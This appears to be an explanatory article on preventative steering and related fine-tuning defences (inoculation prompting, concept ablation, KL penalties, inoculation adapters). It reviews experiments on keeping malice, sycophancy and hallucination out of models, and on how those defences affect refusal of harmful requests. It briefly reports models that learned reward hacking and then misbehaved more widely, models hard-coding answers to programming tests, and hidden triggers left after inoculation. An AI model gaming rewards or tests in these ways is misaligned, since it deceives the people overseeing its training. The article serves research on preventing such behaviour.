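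Without a vector, neither harmless dataset made the model develop any of the three traits. With the "evil" vector, malice stayed at about zero. Sycophancy and hallucination, which the original model showed to some extent, fell to about zero with the corresponding vectors. MMLU scores barely changed.

The one-number model predicts this. If fitting the data requires no change in the trait, then *w* + *s* = 0, and the weights settle at −*s*. The cause is especially clear with the self-generated answers. Because they already match what the model tends to write, training on them alone should change the model very little, so the fall in sycophancy and hallucination must come almost entirely from the vector.

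The method alters the model even when the data need no correction. Less sycophancy and hallucination may be welcome, but a score near zero for either could mean that the model has become more accurate or that it avoids giving definite answers. MMLU would not distinguish these two cases well because its questions are multiple choice. It also does not test how a model responds to requests it should refuse.

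### Effects on refusal

The audit *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* examined that problem in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The auditors trained them on sycophantic or hallucinated answers and added the matching vector at one layer. They used three collections of harmful requests:

- HarmBench, where a classifier decides whether each attack got a harmful answer.
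- StrongREJECT, where a judge model scores how far an answer provides forbidden help.
- The unsafe prompts from XSTest, where a judge model decides whether the answer complies or refuses.

General knowledge gave almost no sign of trouble. As the coefficient rose from 0 to 3, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points for any combination of model and trait, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. Refusal changed much more:

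| Vector and model | HarmBench attack success, from coefficient 0 to 3 | Trait expression at coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% to 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% to 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% to 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% to 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% to 14% | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% to 48% | 76.4 |

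The hallucination vector reduced successful attacks by 39 to 85 percentage points but did not remove most of the hallucination it was supposed to control. Most of the change in refusal had happened by a coefficient of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96 in every model.

The training data may be part of the reason. After training without a vector, HarmBench attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 8% of the time when the data were sycophantic and 61% of the time when they were hallucinated. The other two models showed the same pattern. Training on hallucinated answers seems to weaken refusal by itself, and the vector may have prevented much of that damage. But the auditors did not run the safety tests on the original models, so their results can't show whether the vector preserved existing caution or added to it. They also left out XSTest's harmless prompts, which would have shown whether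 the models had begun to refuse reasonable requests.

The improvement was also uneven. In the two Qwen models, attack success on HarmBench and scores on StrongREJECT approached zero, but one model still complied with roughly 25–30% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and the other with roughly 37–43%. In Llama, HarmBench attack success fell to 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25, then rose again at higher coefficients.

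With the sycophancy vector, whether a model appeared safer depended on the benchmark. HarmBench attacks succeeded more often against Llama, but its compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Qwen2.5-7B improved on HarmBench and StrongREJECT but became slightly more compliant on XSTest. Qwen2.5-14B ended where it began on HarmBench, improved from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT, and worsened from 42% to 59% on XSTest.

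Each result comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals, so the smaller changes may not replicate. The large drops under the hallucination vector are more credible because they appeared in all three models and StrongREJECT scores also trended downward.

The audit also tested inference-time steering, but the results can't be compared fairly with those for preventative steering because inference-time steering had much less of each trait to remove. The auditors subtracted the vectors from the original models, whose trait scores were between 4 and 34, whereas they tested preventative steering during training on data that otherwise raised the scores to between 89 and 100. At the highest strength, inference-time steering brought every trait score below 6. Coherence stayed above 89 except with the hallucination vector on Llama, where it fell to 40. The auditors measured refusal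 only for preventative steering, so the audit doesn't show which method is safer.

Inference-time steering can also affect refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six finished models along directions for traits such as openness and sycophancy. Depending on the trait, this made the models easier or harder to manipulate into answering harmful requests. In all but the smallest model, the effect closely followed the overlap between the steering vector and a direction for refusal. For a steering vector *v* and a refusal direction *r* of length 1, the overlapping part is (*v* · *r*)*r*, and subtracting it from *v* reduced the side effect. Developers could make the same correction before adding a vector in training, but the study did not include that test.

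### Which advantages have evidence behind them

The best-supported advantage of preventative steering over inference-time steering is that it can preserve more of what a model knows. The fact-learning experiment shows this directly by comparing the two methods at the same level of hallucination. The extent of the advantage depends partly on which kind of inference-time steering it is compared with.

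Herbster and colleagues tested methods that steer an activation only when it falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose two tokens have positions 1 and 3 along an honesty direction, the threshold is 2, and honest answers average 4. One of their methods, in its simplest setting, moves the first token to 4 and leaves the second alone. Uniform steering that adds 3 to both tokens would also move the first to 4, but it would move the second to 6, which is higher than usual for an honest answer.

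In experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, uniform steering lowered performance on MMLU and two tests of general helpfulness, even at the strengths chosen to work best. A selective method that reflects activations across the threshold preserved performance better and produced less repetition in long conversations. The other selective method, used in the example, was nearly as good, but it still reduced the Llama model's capabilities somewhat when the target was honesty. Nobody ran the fact-learning test with either selective method, so some of the 42-point gap in that test may come from the crude form of subtraction rather than a general weakness of steering finished models.

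Preventative steering adds the direction only during training, so by design the finished model needs no hook at deployment. This is useful only if the model's weights have avoided the trait. Only experiments can show whether they have, and in the audit much of the trait was usually still there.

Experiments support inference-time steering as a repair for models that have already gone wrong, strongly for honesty in the 70-billion-parameter model and partially in the smaller vision model. Because it leaves the weights unchanged, developers can adjust its strength or remove it completely. This makes it the better choice when they discover a trait after training, or when different users need different settings. If developers control the training and can name the trait beforehand, the fact-learning results favour preventative steering, with refusal tests alongside the usual checks of knowledge.

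Developers could also steer both during training and at deployment. In the one-number model, training with a vector of 2 leaves a trait level of 1, so subtracting 1 at deployment would remove the rest of the trait, while an undefended model would need a subtraction of 3. The smaller subtraction might do less damage to the model's other behavior, but none of these experiments tried the combination.

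## Why supplying a trait can stop a model from learning it

Adding the "evil" vector to a finished model makes it more malicious, yet Grant and colleagues found that adding it during training cut the malice score from 91.7 to 33.3. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- Explaining away: with the vector present, malicious answers are less surprising, so the weights have less to learn from them.
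- Gradient reversal: the vector supplies more malice than the answers call for, so training pushes the weights the other way.
- Association: the model learns to be malicious when the vector is present, and the habit fades when the vector goes.

All three are more plausible if fine-tuning tends to add much the same shift to a model's activations in every context, because a single fixed vector could then replace that shift.

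### A trait as one constant shift

Evidence for such a shift comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to tell Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved cats, and had it write number sequences. They removed sequences with a recognisable link to cats and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the others. Averaged over six training runs, the trained copy named the cat as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original model.

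They then compared the shift in activations that the cat prompt caused in the model that wrote the numbers with the shift that training caused, without the cat prompt, in the model that learned from them. The two shifts pointed in increasingly similar directions as training went on. For a model trained on ordinary number sequences, the cosine similarity was only about 0.1.

Adding the training shift to the original model's activations produced the love of cats without any training. When Blank and colleagues reset the trained model's activations along that one direction to the original model's values, more than half of the preference disappeared. That direction therefore accounted for much, but not all, of what the model had learned.

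The malicious conversations have a similar origin. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote them under prompts that brought out malice, and Grant and colleagues trained the same model on them. Training therefore probably adds a shift close to the one those prompts produced, and the "evil" vector is an estimate of that kind of shift. This is an inference, because Blank and colleagues did not train on malicious answers or test preventative steering.

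Their results also depended on how they trained. The love of cats transferred when they trained adapters but not when they trained all the weights. Training all the weights still installed some steering vectors, but more weakly. Transfer also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The gradients had a small but consistent component along the cat direction. With plain gradient descent, a few adapter weights with very large gradients dominated the updates, and the love of cats did not transfer. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradients, so a small, consistent signal can build up. Grant and colleagues trained adapters with a variant of Adam, so their experiments met both conditions for transfer.

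### Comparing the vector with a prompt

To test the explanations, Grant and colleagues compared the vector with inoculation prompting, which puts a request for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts but not in the deployment prompts. They placed one of three instructions to be cruel, chosen at random, before each training conversation. The model scored 31.6 for malice, close to the 33.3 they got with the vector.

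The scores are close partly because of how the researchers chose the settings. A larger coefficient makes the vector stronger, and a smaller set of instructions makes the prompts stronger, so a careless comparison could favour either method. Grant and colleagues chose settings that let the model learn a similar amount of capitalisation from the malicious answers in capital letters. They first took the smallest set of instructions that let the model learn at least half as much capitalisation as undefended training, which was three instructions. They then took the coefficient that gave the closest amount of capitalisation, which was 2. On the questions used to choose these settings, the models wrote 54.8% of their letters in capitals after training with the prompts, 50.8% with the vector and 99.4% with no defence.

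Pairing the runs by malice instead shows how much capitalisation each method gave up for similar protection:

| Vector: coefficient | Malice | Capitals | Prompts: number of instructions | Malice | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% | 10 | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% | 5 | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% | 4 | 49.1 | 62.7% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% | 3 | 32.7 | 50.1% |

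The vector preserved more of the capitals in every pair, by between 2 and 18 percentage points. But these are single runs, and the gap may depend on how the loss was computed. Grant and colleagues computed it on every token, including the user's question and the added instruction. When they computed it only on the answers, the share of capitals that the set of three instructions preserved on the selection questions rose from 54.8% to 75.1%.

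Like strong vectors, strong prompts remove nearly all the malice only by also blocking the capitals. With a single fixed instruction, malice fell to 1.8 and capitals to 2.4%. A full explanation therefore has to account for both the missing malice and the model's failure to learn a harmless habit that has no obvious connection with the vector or the instructions.

### Explaining away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a formal version of explaining away for training that maximises a reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The best possible model under those terms is:

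new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ *β*)

Here *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If the reward is a sum of terms, one for each concept, each term multiplies the probability by its own factor.

For example, suppose training would normally make a flattering answer 6 times as likely relative to a plain one, with a factor of 2 because it is more helpful and a factor of 3 because it flatters. If the developer adds a vector that already makes the answer 3 times as likely, training only needs to change the weights enough to double its relative probability, and that doubling remains when the vector is removed. If the vector made the answer 12 times as likely, training would have to change the weights to halve its relative probability. Without the vector, the finished model would then be less inclined to give the flattering answer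 than the original model was.

Bhalla and colleagues treat prompts and vectors as two ways of supplying the concept. A prompt adds evidence that the concept is relevant, while a vector raises the model's starting probability for the concept. In their approximation, both add to the log-odds of the concept, and the vector's contribution is proportional to its coefficient.

In one test of this idea, 5% of the training prompts for Llama-3.1-8B contained planted traits, including formality, overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins. Steering and inoculation prompting during training both substantially reduced the traits compared with the unprotected model, by amounts that varied with the trait. This extends the evidence to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It does not show that explaining away was the cause, because gradient reversal or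 association would also reduce the traits.

If the vector accounts for the malice in an answer, the answer should be easier to predict with the vector present, so the loss should be lower. This would also weaken the gradient the model learns from. A language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If it assigns probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, the gradient pushes that token's score up by 1 − *p*. When *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss falls and the push shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5.

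Grant and colleagues measured the loss on the malicious answers before any training:

| Added to the model | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 |
| Malicious instructions | 3.358 |
| Neutral instructions | 3.831 |
| "Evil" vector, coefficient 2 | 3.968 |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 |

The geometric average of the probability the model gave the correct next token was about 2.5% with nothing added, 3.5% with the malicious instructions and 1.9% with the "evil" vector. The instructions made the answers easier to predict, as explaining away implies, but the vector made them harder to predict, by about as much as a random vector did.

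Weaker vectors did lower the loss, which was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75 and still below its starting value at 1. But protection kept improving at higher coefficients, as the malice score fell from 63.3 at a coefficient of 1 to 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. Protection therefore does not require a lower average loss.

The vector might make the malicious words easier to predict and the rest of the answer harder, which an average over every token could hide. Grant and colleagues did not measure the malicious words separately, so this remains possible.

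### Where the gradient reverses

The gradient gives more information than the loss, because it shows which way training pushes. Let ∇*ₜ* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at token *t*. Moving the activation in the opposite direction, −∇*ₜ*, lowers the loss fastest. Grant and colleagues measured how far this direction agrees with the trait vector *v*:

gradient cosine = (−∇*ₜ* · *v*) ÷ (|∇*ₜ*| |*v*|)

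If the value is positive, more of the trait would lower the loss, so training pushes the model towards it, and if the value is negative, training pushes the model away from it.

Averaged over the tokens of 200 malicious conversations, the cosine was 0.0122 with nothing added. Adding the "evil" vector at a coefficient of 2 changed it to −0.0214, which means the push towards malice became a push away from it. The malicious instructions only brought the cosine close to zero, at 0.0023, and with neutral instructions it was 0.0145.

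These numbers are tiny. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative, so a value of 0.0122 at a single token could easily be chance. An average of that size over thousands of tokens is harder to attribute to chance, because random values mostly cancel. It resembles the weak but consistent signal that Blank and colleagues found along the cat direction.

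The change of sign has a simple relationship to the loss. Let *L*(*α*) be the total loss on a text when the software adds *αv* at every token. Raising *α* by a small amount d*α* moves each activation by *v* d*α*, which changes the loss by (∇*ₜ* · *v*) d*α* at each position. Adding up the positions gives:

d*L*/d*α* = Σ*ₜ* ∇*ₜ* · *v*

The left side is the slope of the loss as the coefficient increases, and the right side is the sum of the gradients' projections onto *v*. As long as the total push is towards the trait, this sum is negative and a larger coefficient lowers the loss. The loss reaches its minimum where the total push changes direction, and increasing the coefficient beyond that point raises the loss.

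The same thing happens in the one-number model. Before training, *w* is 0 and the loss is ½(*s* − 3)², where *s* is the added vector. With no vector, the loss is 4.5 and the push on *w* is +3. With a vector of 3, both are zero. A vector of 7 raises the loss to 8 and reverses the gradient, making the push −4.

Grant and colleagues found the lowest loss at a coefficient of 0.75, and the cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. They repeated the measurement with two vectors, two sets of answers and a range of prompts. In all 44 curves, the cosine changed sign within 0.41 of the coefficient with the lowest loss. The match is approximate because the average cosine gives every token equal weight, while tokens with large gradients affect the loss more.

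The higher loss at a coefficient of 2 is therefore consistent with the vector supplying the trait, but supplying more of *v* than the answers require. The same equation covers both explaining away, which happens with a weak vector, and gradient reversal, which happens with a strong one.

The effect depends on *v* representing the trait in the data. A random vector also creates a push against itself, because training tends to undo any added disturbance. But undefended training had almost no push along the random direction, so there was nothing useful to reverse, and the push towards malice remained.

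Training changes weights, not activations, so a reversed gradient in the residual stream might not lead to a reversed change in the model. Grant and colleagues checked this by taking one training step on each of 100 malicious conversations, with and without the vector. They then measured how each step changed the activations when the vector was absent. At layers 20 and 24, the step taken with the vector moved the activations less towards malice, or further away from it, than the step taken without it in every conversation. At layer 16, it did so in 88% of them.

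The reversal is strongest at the start. With the vector present, the cosine moved toward zero over the full training run, from −0.0226 to −0.0040, as expected if the weights gradually adjust to the vector. Malice levelled off early in the same run but rose slowly throughout training with the prompts.

The real model still scored 63.3 for malice at a coefficient of 1, which is already past the point where the loss is at its minimum. This does not fit the one-number model, in which the weights have nothing to learn at the minimum and protection should be complete there. Stopping the push along *v* is evidently not enough to stop the model from learning the trait.

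### Forcing and removing the push

Grant and colleagues tested this directly by changing the gradients during training. At the output of every layer, they took the part of each token's gradient that lay along the "evil" direction and did one of three things. They forced it to point away from the trait, forced it to point towards the trait, or removed it. These runs made one pass through the data instead of three, so the scores are comparable with each other but not with the earlier ones:

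| Training answers and defence | Gradient unchanged | Forced away from trait | Forced towards trait | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, none | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Malicious, with the vector | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Malicious, with the prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Harmless, none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

The direction of the push affects what the model learns. Forcing the model away from the trait prevented almost all the malice, and forcing it towards the trait produced malice even from harmless answers. The same changes along a random direction had neither effect, with scores between 90.2 and 91.8 in undefended training.

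However, removing the direct push along *v*, the "evil" direction, barely changed undefended training, and the model still learned to be malicious. This agrees with the result at the minimum of the loss and rules out the simplest version of gradient reversal, in which malice enters the weights only along *v*.

The forced changes are also much stronger than those in normal training, where opposing pushes largely cancel. For example, if two tokens have pushes of +0.3 and −0.2 along *v*, the average is +0.05. Forcing both away from the trait makes them −0.3 and −0.2, with an average of −0.25, which is five times the original size. Over three passes through the data, forcing the gradient away from the trait drove the activations so far from their usual range that the model produced only gibberish. Even in one pass, forcing it towards the trait lowered coherence from 89.4 to 31.0. These experiments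 show that a push of this kind can control malice, but not how much of the vector's protection comes from it.

In the runs with the vector, removing the gradient along *v* raised malice from 23.6 to 43.2. Undefended training gave about 90 with or without that gradient, so roughly 70% of the vector's protection survived, compared with all of the prompts' protection.

Most of the vector's effect on training must therefore involve other directions. To find them, Grant and colleagues subtracted each conversation's gradient without the vector from its gradient with the vector. A single direction accounted for 65.2% of the squared size of these differences, but its cosine with *v* was only 0.254. They calculated that less than 8% of the total lay along *v*. This is probably because the layers after the 20th respond to the added vector by changing many other features, which also alters the gradients.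 No experiment has yet shown which of these changes protect the model.

### Learning to associate the trait with the vector

With the other directions, the model could learn during training to associate malice with the vector and be malicious only when the vector is present, much as it might learn to answer in French only when the question is in French. The vector would then work as a cue regardless of its meaning.

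Grant and colleagues tested that possibility with vectors unrelated to malice, rescaled to the length of the "evil" vector. Models trained with a random vector kept 98% of the malice that undefended training produced, and those trained with a sycophancy vector kept 95%. The random vector raised the loss almost as much as the "evil" one, so it was unlikely to be too weak to serve as a cue. Arbitrary prompts did little better, with 97% of the malice remaining after training with irrelevant facts and 95% after training with neutral instructions.

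Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Inoculation Prompting* that an instruction protects only if its meaning fits the trait. These results make it unlikely that protection comes from the model associating the trait with an arbitrary cue. They don't rule out association with a cue that already evokes the trait, because such a vector or prompt would protect the model under any of the three accounts.

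The loss of the capitals is the strongest sign that some association takes place. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose a rough mathematical model of how an instruction protects. In it, the best instruction brings out as much of the unwanted trait and as little of the wanted one as possible before training. An instruction to be cruel does not mention capitals, so the trained model should still learn them. Yet one such instruction blocked nearly all the capitals in Grant and colleagues' experiment. When Grant and colleagues tried the reverse, a single instruction that mentioned only capitals, the model learned 18% as much malice as in undefended training.

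Both results are hard to account for by explaining away. They are easier to account for by association, because a model that ties everything in the answers to the instruction will drop all of it when the instruction is removed. The effect depends heavily on the training method. The model learned 80% of the malice when trained with three different instructions to write in capitals, and 79% with a single instruction and the training settings that Tan, Woodruff and colleagues had used.

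*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studies two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. After inoculation prompting, new prompts brought a behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had during training. Similarity in wording or meaning was a poorer predictor. This result is a correlation and comes from prompts rather than vectors, so it gives only limited support to the view that vectors work by association.

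For vectors, the main sign of association is that strong ones also keep the model from writing in capitals. The model may learn to write in capitals while its activations are far from their usual range, and this learning may not carry over when they return to normal. Or a strong vector may disrupt learning in general. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Traits the model already has

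The explanations differ most clearly for a model that is already malicious. If the vector were only a cue, training with it would do little to make such a model less malicious, because the model could keep giving malicious answers with the vector present and nothing would discourage it from giving them without the vector. If the vector protected a model only by making the answers less surprising, it would have little effect here, because the model already predicts malicious answers well.

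Gradient reversal instead predicts that, in the one-number model, the final value of *w* depends on the added vector and not on where *w* starts. Suppose undefended training has already taken *w* to 3. Adding a vector of 2 raises the total to 5, which is too high, so further training moves *w* down to 1. If *w* starts at 0, training with the same vector also takes it to 1.

Grant and colleagues found almost exactly this. When they retrained the malicious model described earlier, the reduction was 8.9 points at a coefficient of 0.5, 61.0 points at 2, and 88.4 points at 9. At every coefficient they tried in both settings, the reduction was within 2.8 points of what the same vector prevented in a model that started without the trait.

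The prompts did very little for the same model. Sets of 1 to 10 instructions lowered malice by at most 1.6 points, although the smaller sets prevented nearly all of it in a fresh model. The prompts had somewhat more effect on a less malicious model, which initially scored 34.3. Its score fell to 30.3 after further training without protection, to 25.5 on average with single instructions, and to 2.1 with the vector.

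Other traits followed the same pattern, except hallucination. In models that had already learned the trait from undefended training, the vector lowered pirate speech from 87.9 to 12.9 and writing in capitals from 97.8 to 25.1.

Gradient reversal therefore explains the vector's effects better than the alternatives, provided it covers more than the single direction *v*. It predicts the higher loss, the backward shift in the activations and the removal of existing traits. The prompts' effects need a different explanation, probably a combination of explaining away and association.

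Grant and colleagues also tested whether the prompts act like vectors. They measured the average shift that the malicious instructions caused at each layer, then trained with those shifts added in place of the instructions. The resulting model was well protected, with a malice score of 13.0. But its gradients during training differed more from those produced with the instructions than the gradients from undefended training did. Similar scores can evidently come from different changes in training, so a result for one method may not hold for the other.

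### Predicting protection before training

Measuring the gradient cosine takes one pass through a few hundred examples and no training, so a developer could use it to reject a poor vector before starting a training run.

Grant and colleagues tried this with vectors for the wrong trait. On the original model, the "evil" vector produced a push away from both malice and sycophancy. The sycophancy vector produced a push away from sycophancy, but at layer 20 the push towards malice remained even at a coefficient of 5. The cosine therefore predicted that the "evil" vector would protect against both traits and the sycophancy vector only against its own:

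| Training answers | Undefended | "Evil" vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 91.7 | 44.5 at coefficient 1.5 | 81.4 at coefficient 5 |
| Sycophantic | 94.1 | 59.2 at coefficient 5 | 56.2 at coefficient 1.5 |

The prediction held, although the "evil" vector needed a coefficient of 5 to do about as much against sycophancy as the sycophancy vector did at 1.5. The two vectors have similar lengths, so a difference in strength does not explain the asymmetry. On malicious answers, adding the sycophancy vector only made the loss worse, and the loss was lowest when the researchers subtracted some of that vector instead. This suggests that the sycophancy vector doesn't stop the model from learning malice because sycophancy doesn't help to account for malicious answers. It is less clear why the "evil" vector helps against sycophancy.

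Across more traits and models, the cosine was a less reliable guide:

| Model and trait | Coefficient | Cosine without vector | Cosine with vector | Undefended score | Score with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pirate speech | 2 | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, capitals | 2 | 0.0055 | −0.0238 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Spanish | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
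| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 2 | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 9 | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, malice | 2 | 0.0186 | −0.0233 | 90.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, malice | 3 | 0.0112 | −0.0248 | 92.6 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, malice | 6 | 0.0034 | −0.0646 | 90.9 | 55.8 |

The vector lowered the trait in every case, and the cosine with the vector present was negative in all but one. But a more negative cosine did not reliably mean more protection. Llama had the most negative cosine, yet more than half of the malice remained. For Spanish, the vector blocked the trait completely without reversing the gradient. Grant and colleagues traced the lack of reversal to an unlucky choice of coefficient, as the cosine was clearly negative at 1.5 and 3 but close to zero in a narrow range around 2.

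Hallucination is the more serious exception. The vector strongly reversed the gradient, yet most of the hallucination remained. Much of it also remained in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, which steered layer 16 of the same model instead of layer 20, so the choice of layer probably doesn't fully explain the result. One untested explanation is that the vector captures only part of what the model learns from hallucinated answers, such as a confident tone, and the model can still learn the rest in other ways.

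On Qwen3-4B, a smaller and newer model, the measurement did predict a failure. For this model, Grant and colleagues used a slightly different version of the cosine, averaging the gradients over tokens before comparing them with the vector. For pirate speech, the vector reversed the push, and the score after training was 2.5 instead of 95.2. For hallucination, the push already pointed away from the trait without the vector, so there was nothing to reverse, and the vector had almost no effect. The score was 98.5, compared with 99.2 after undefended training.

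A vector can apparently "supply" a trait well enough to protect against it without being strong enough to bring it out in the model's answers. In the pirate experiment, adding the same vector at the same strength to the original Qwen3-4B did not make it talk like a pirate (it scored 0.1).

The vector has to represent the intended trait, and such a vector can be hard to find in a model that rarely shows the trait. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play an evil assistant, the judge rated none of its 1,000 answers as malicious, and nearly all of them were refusals. The usual subtraction produced a direction that separated refusals from ordinary answers, and adding it during training gave no protection. Grant and colleagues had to run Qwen3-4B on malicious answers written by Qwen2.5-14B to get a vector that worked.

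These measurements all concern a trait found in every training answer. The average cosine could be misleading for a shortcut that depends on a cue, such as the watermark on the smiling faces. Training might push towards the cue's direction in examples with one label and away from it in examples with the other. These pushes would cancel in the average, so the cosine could be close to zero even while the model was learning to rely on the cue. A developer checking for this kind of shortcut would need to measure the cosine separately for each label.

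## Other ways to keep an unwanted trait out during training

Preventative steering depends on a good vector, and for Qwen3-4B the usual procedure produced one that gave no protection against malice. Researchers have several other methods for the same problem, which differ in what they do to the unwanted trait while the model trains:

| Method | What it does to the trait during training | What developers remove before deployment |
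|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Pushes the activations towards it with a fixed vector | The vector |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks for it | The instruction |
| Inoculation adapter | Produces it with frozen added weights | The frozen weights |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Deletes its directions from the activations | The deletion step |
| KL regularization | Nothing specific, but penalises changes in behaviour on neutral data | The penalty |

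Gradient routing takes yet another approach, confining the updates from unwanted behaviour to a part of the model that developers later delete.

### Asking for the trait

Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations, only an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" before each training example.

Anthropic has used the method in production. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the company's reinforcement learning by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned reward hacking went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable cut this wider misalignment by 75–90%. For example, a reduction of that size would lower a 20% rate of misaligned behaviour to 2–5%. The models could still learn to reward hack, but the instruction largely kept this from leading to misbehaviour elsewhere.

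Anthropic later used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). The paper gives no figures for how much the method helped either model.

Africa and Holmes also tested a version of inoculation prompting on a shortcut in the strict sense. They trained three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on programming solutions that hard-coded the answers. After training without a defense, the models hard-coded answers to 87–99% of new problems. With inoculation prompting, they did so on 5–6%, and 60–67% of their solutions were correct.

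That version came from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which also adds a small set of clean examples under other prompts, so the result can't be attributed to the instruction alone. The models also learned to hard-code by imitation, rather than discovering it while optimizing for a reward. Even so, this is stronger evidence about shortcuts than any experiment on malice. The same version did much less against sycophancy. It lowered the rate at which a Qwen model endorsed users' wrong answers from 29.8% to 17.7%, but barely changed an OLMo model's rate, from 14.9% to 14.7%.

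The method becomes unreliable if the model refuses the request, cannot carry it out, or has not been trained to follow instructions. *Conditional misalignment* shows that the method can also leave hidden triggers.

### Deleting the trait

Concept ablation fine-tuning looks like the opposite of preventative steering. At chosen layers, the software removes whatever part of each activation lies along the unwanted directions:

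new activation = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

The columns of *Q* are the unwanted directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other. With a single direction *v*, this subtracts the part of *h* that points along *v*.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, *v* was (3, 1), and steering moved an activation from (2, 5) to (8, 7). Deleting the part along *v* turns both points into (−1.3, 3.9). Because the deletion removes any movement along *v*, learning to write more of *v* into the residual stream doesn't help the model.

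The one-number model shows why supplying a trait and deleting it can have the same effect on the weights. Adding a vector of 3 already matches the target of 3, so *w* stays at 0. Deletion fixes the total at 0 for any *w*, so the loss stays at ½(0 − 3)² = 4.5. The gradient is therefore zero, and *w* again stays at 0.

In a real network, the model could still learn the trait after deletion, because the training answers remain hard to predict and any other way of producing the trait lowers the loss. The model could use a direction outside *Q*, or rebuild the trait in a layer after the deletion. When Grant and colleagues removed only the gradient along the "evil" direction, the model became almost as malicious as before. Concept ablation is more thorough, because it removes the activation as well as the gradient and can cover several directions, but it still leaves the model similar ways to produce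 the trait.

Like P-ClArC, deletion removes the differences between examples that adding a constant vector preserves, so it should work better against a cue like the watermark. Nobody has compared deletion with adding a constant vector on such a cue in a language model.

In the original method, researchers find the directions in *Q* by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning on the task, then reading examples to decide which of the main differences represent the unwanted concept. Riché and colleagues instead compared the original model with a copy with an adapter trained to show the trait. At each of three layers, they took the five directions along which the activations differed most. A judge model read the passages that activated each direction most strongly, and they deleted the directions it rated at least 70 out of 100 for relevance.

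### Holding the whole model back

KL regularization does not require developers to identify the trait. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + *λ* × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose the original model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and fine-tuning changes this to 50% each. The divergence is:

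0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.51

With *λ* = 0.1, this adds about 0.05 to the loss. Riché and colleagues measured the divergence on ordinary instructions unrelated to the task, usually 1,000 of them, so the model could change freely on the training data but was penalized for changing elsewhere.

The penalty's weakness is that it applies equally to habits the developer wants. If the second answer in the example were in French rather than flattering, the penalty would be the same. Riché and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test needs one wanted and one unwanted trait, both of which spread beyond the training data. Otherwise, a method could do well just by preventing the model from learning anything general.

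### Producing the trait with frozen weights

An inoculation adapter is a LoRA adapter that shows the unwanted trait. In the experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on French answers recommending reckless behaviour in extreme sports, Riché and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They took 5,000 general conversations unrelated to sport and had another model rewrite the answers to be severely misaligned.
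2. They trained an adapter on these conversations for one pass. This adapter carried the misalignment but not the French.
3. They froze it and attached a second, untrained adapter.
4. They trained the second adapter on the French sports answers while the first stayed active.
5. They discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

For a table of weights *W* and an input *x*, the model computes (*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂)*x* during training, and training changes only *B*₂ and *A*₂. The deployed model computes (*W* + *B*₂*A*₂)*x*.

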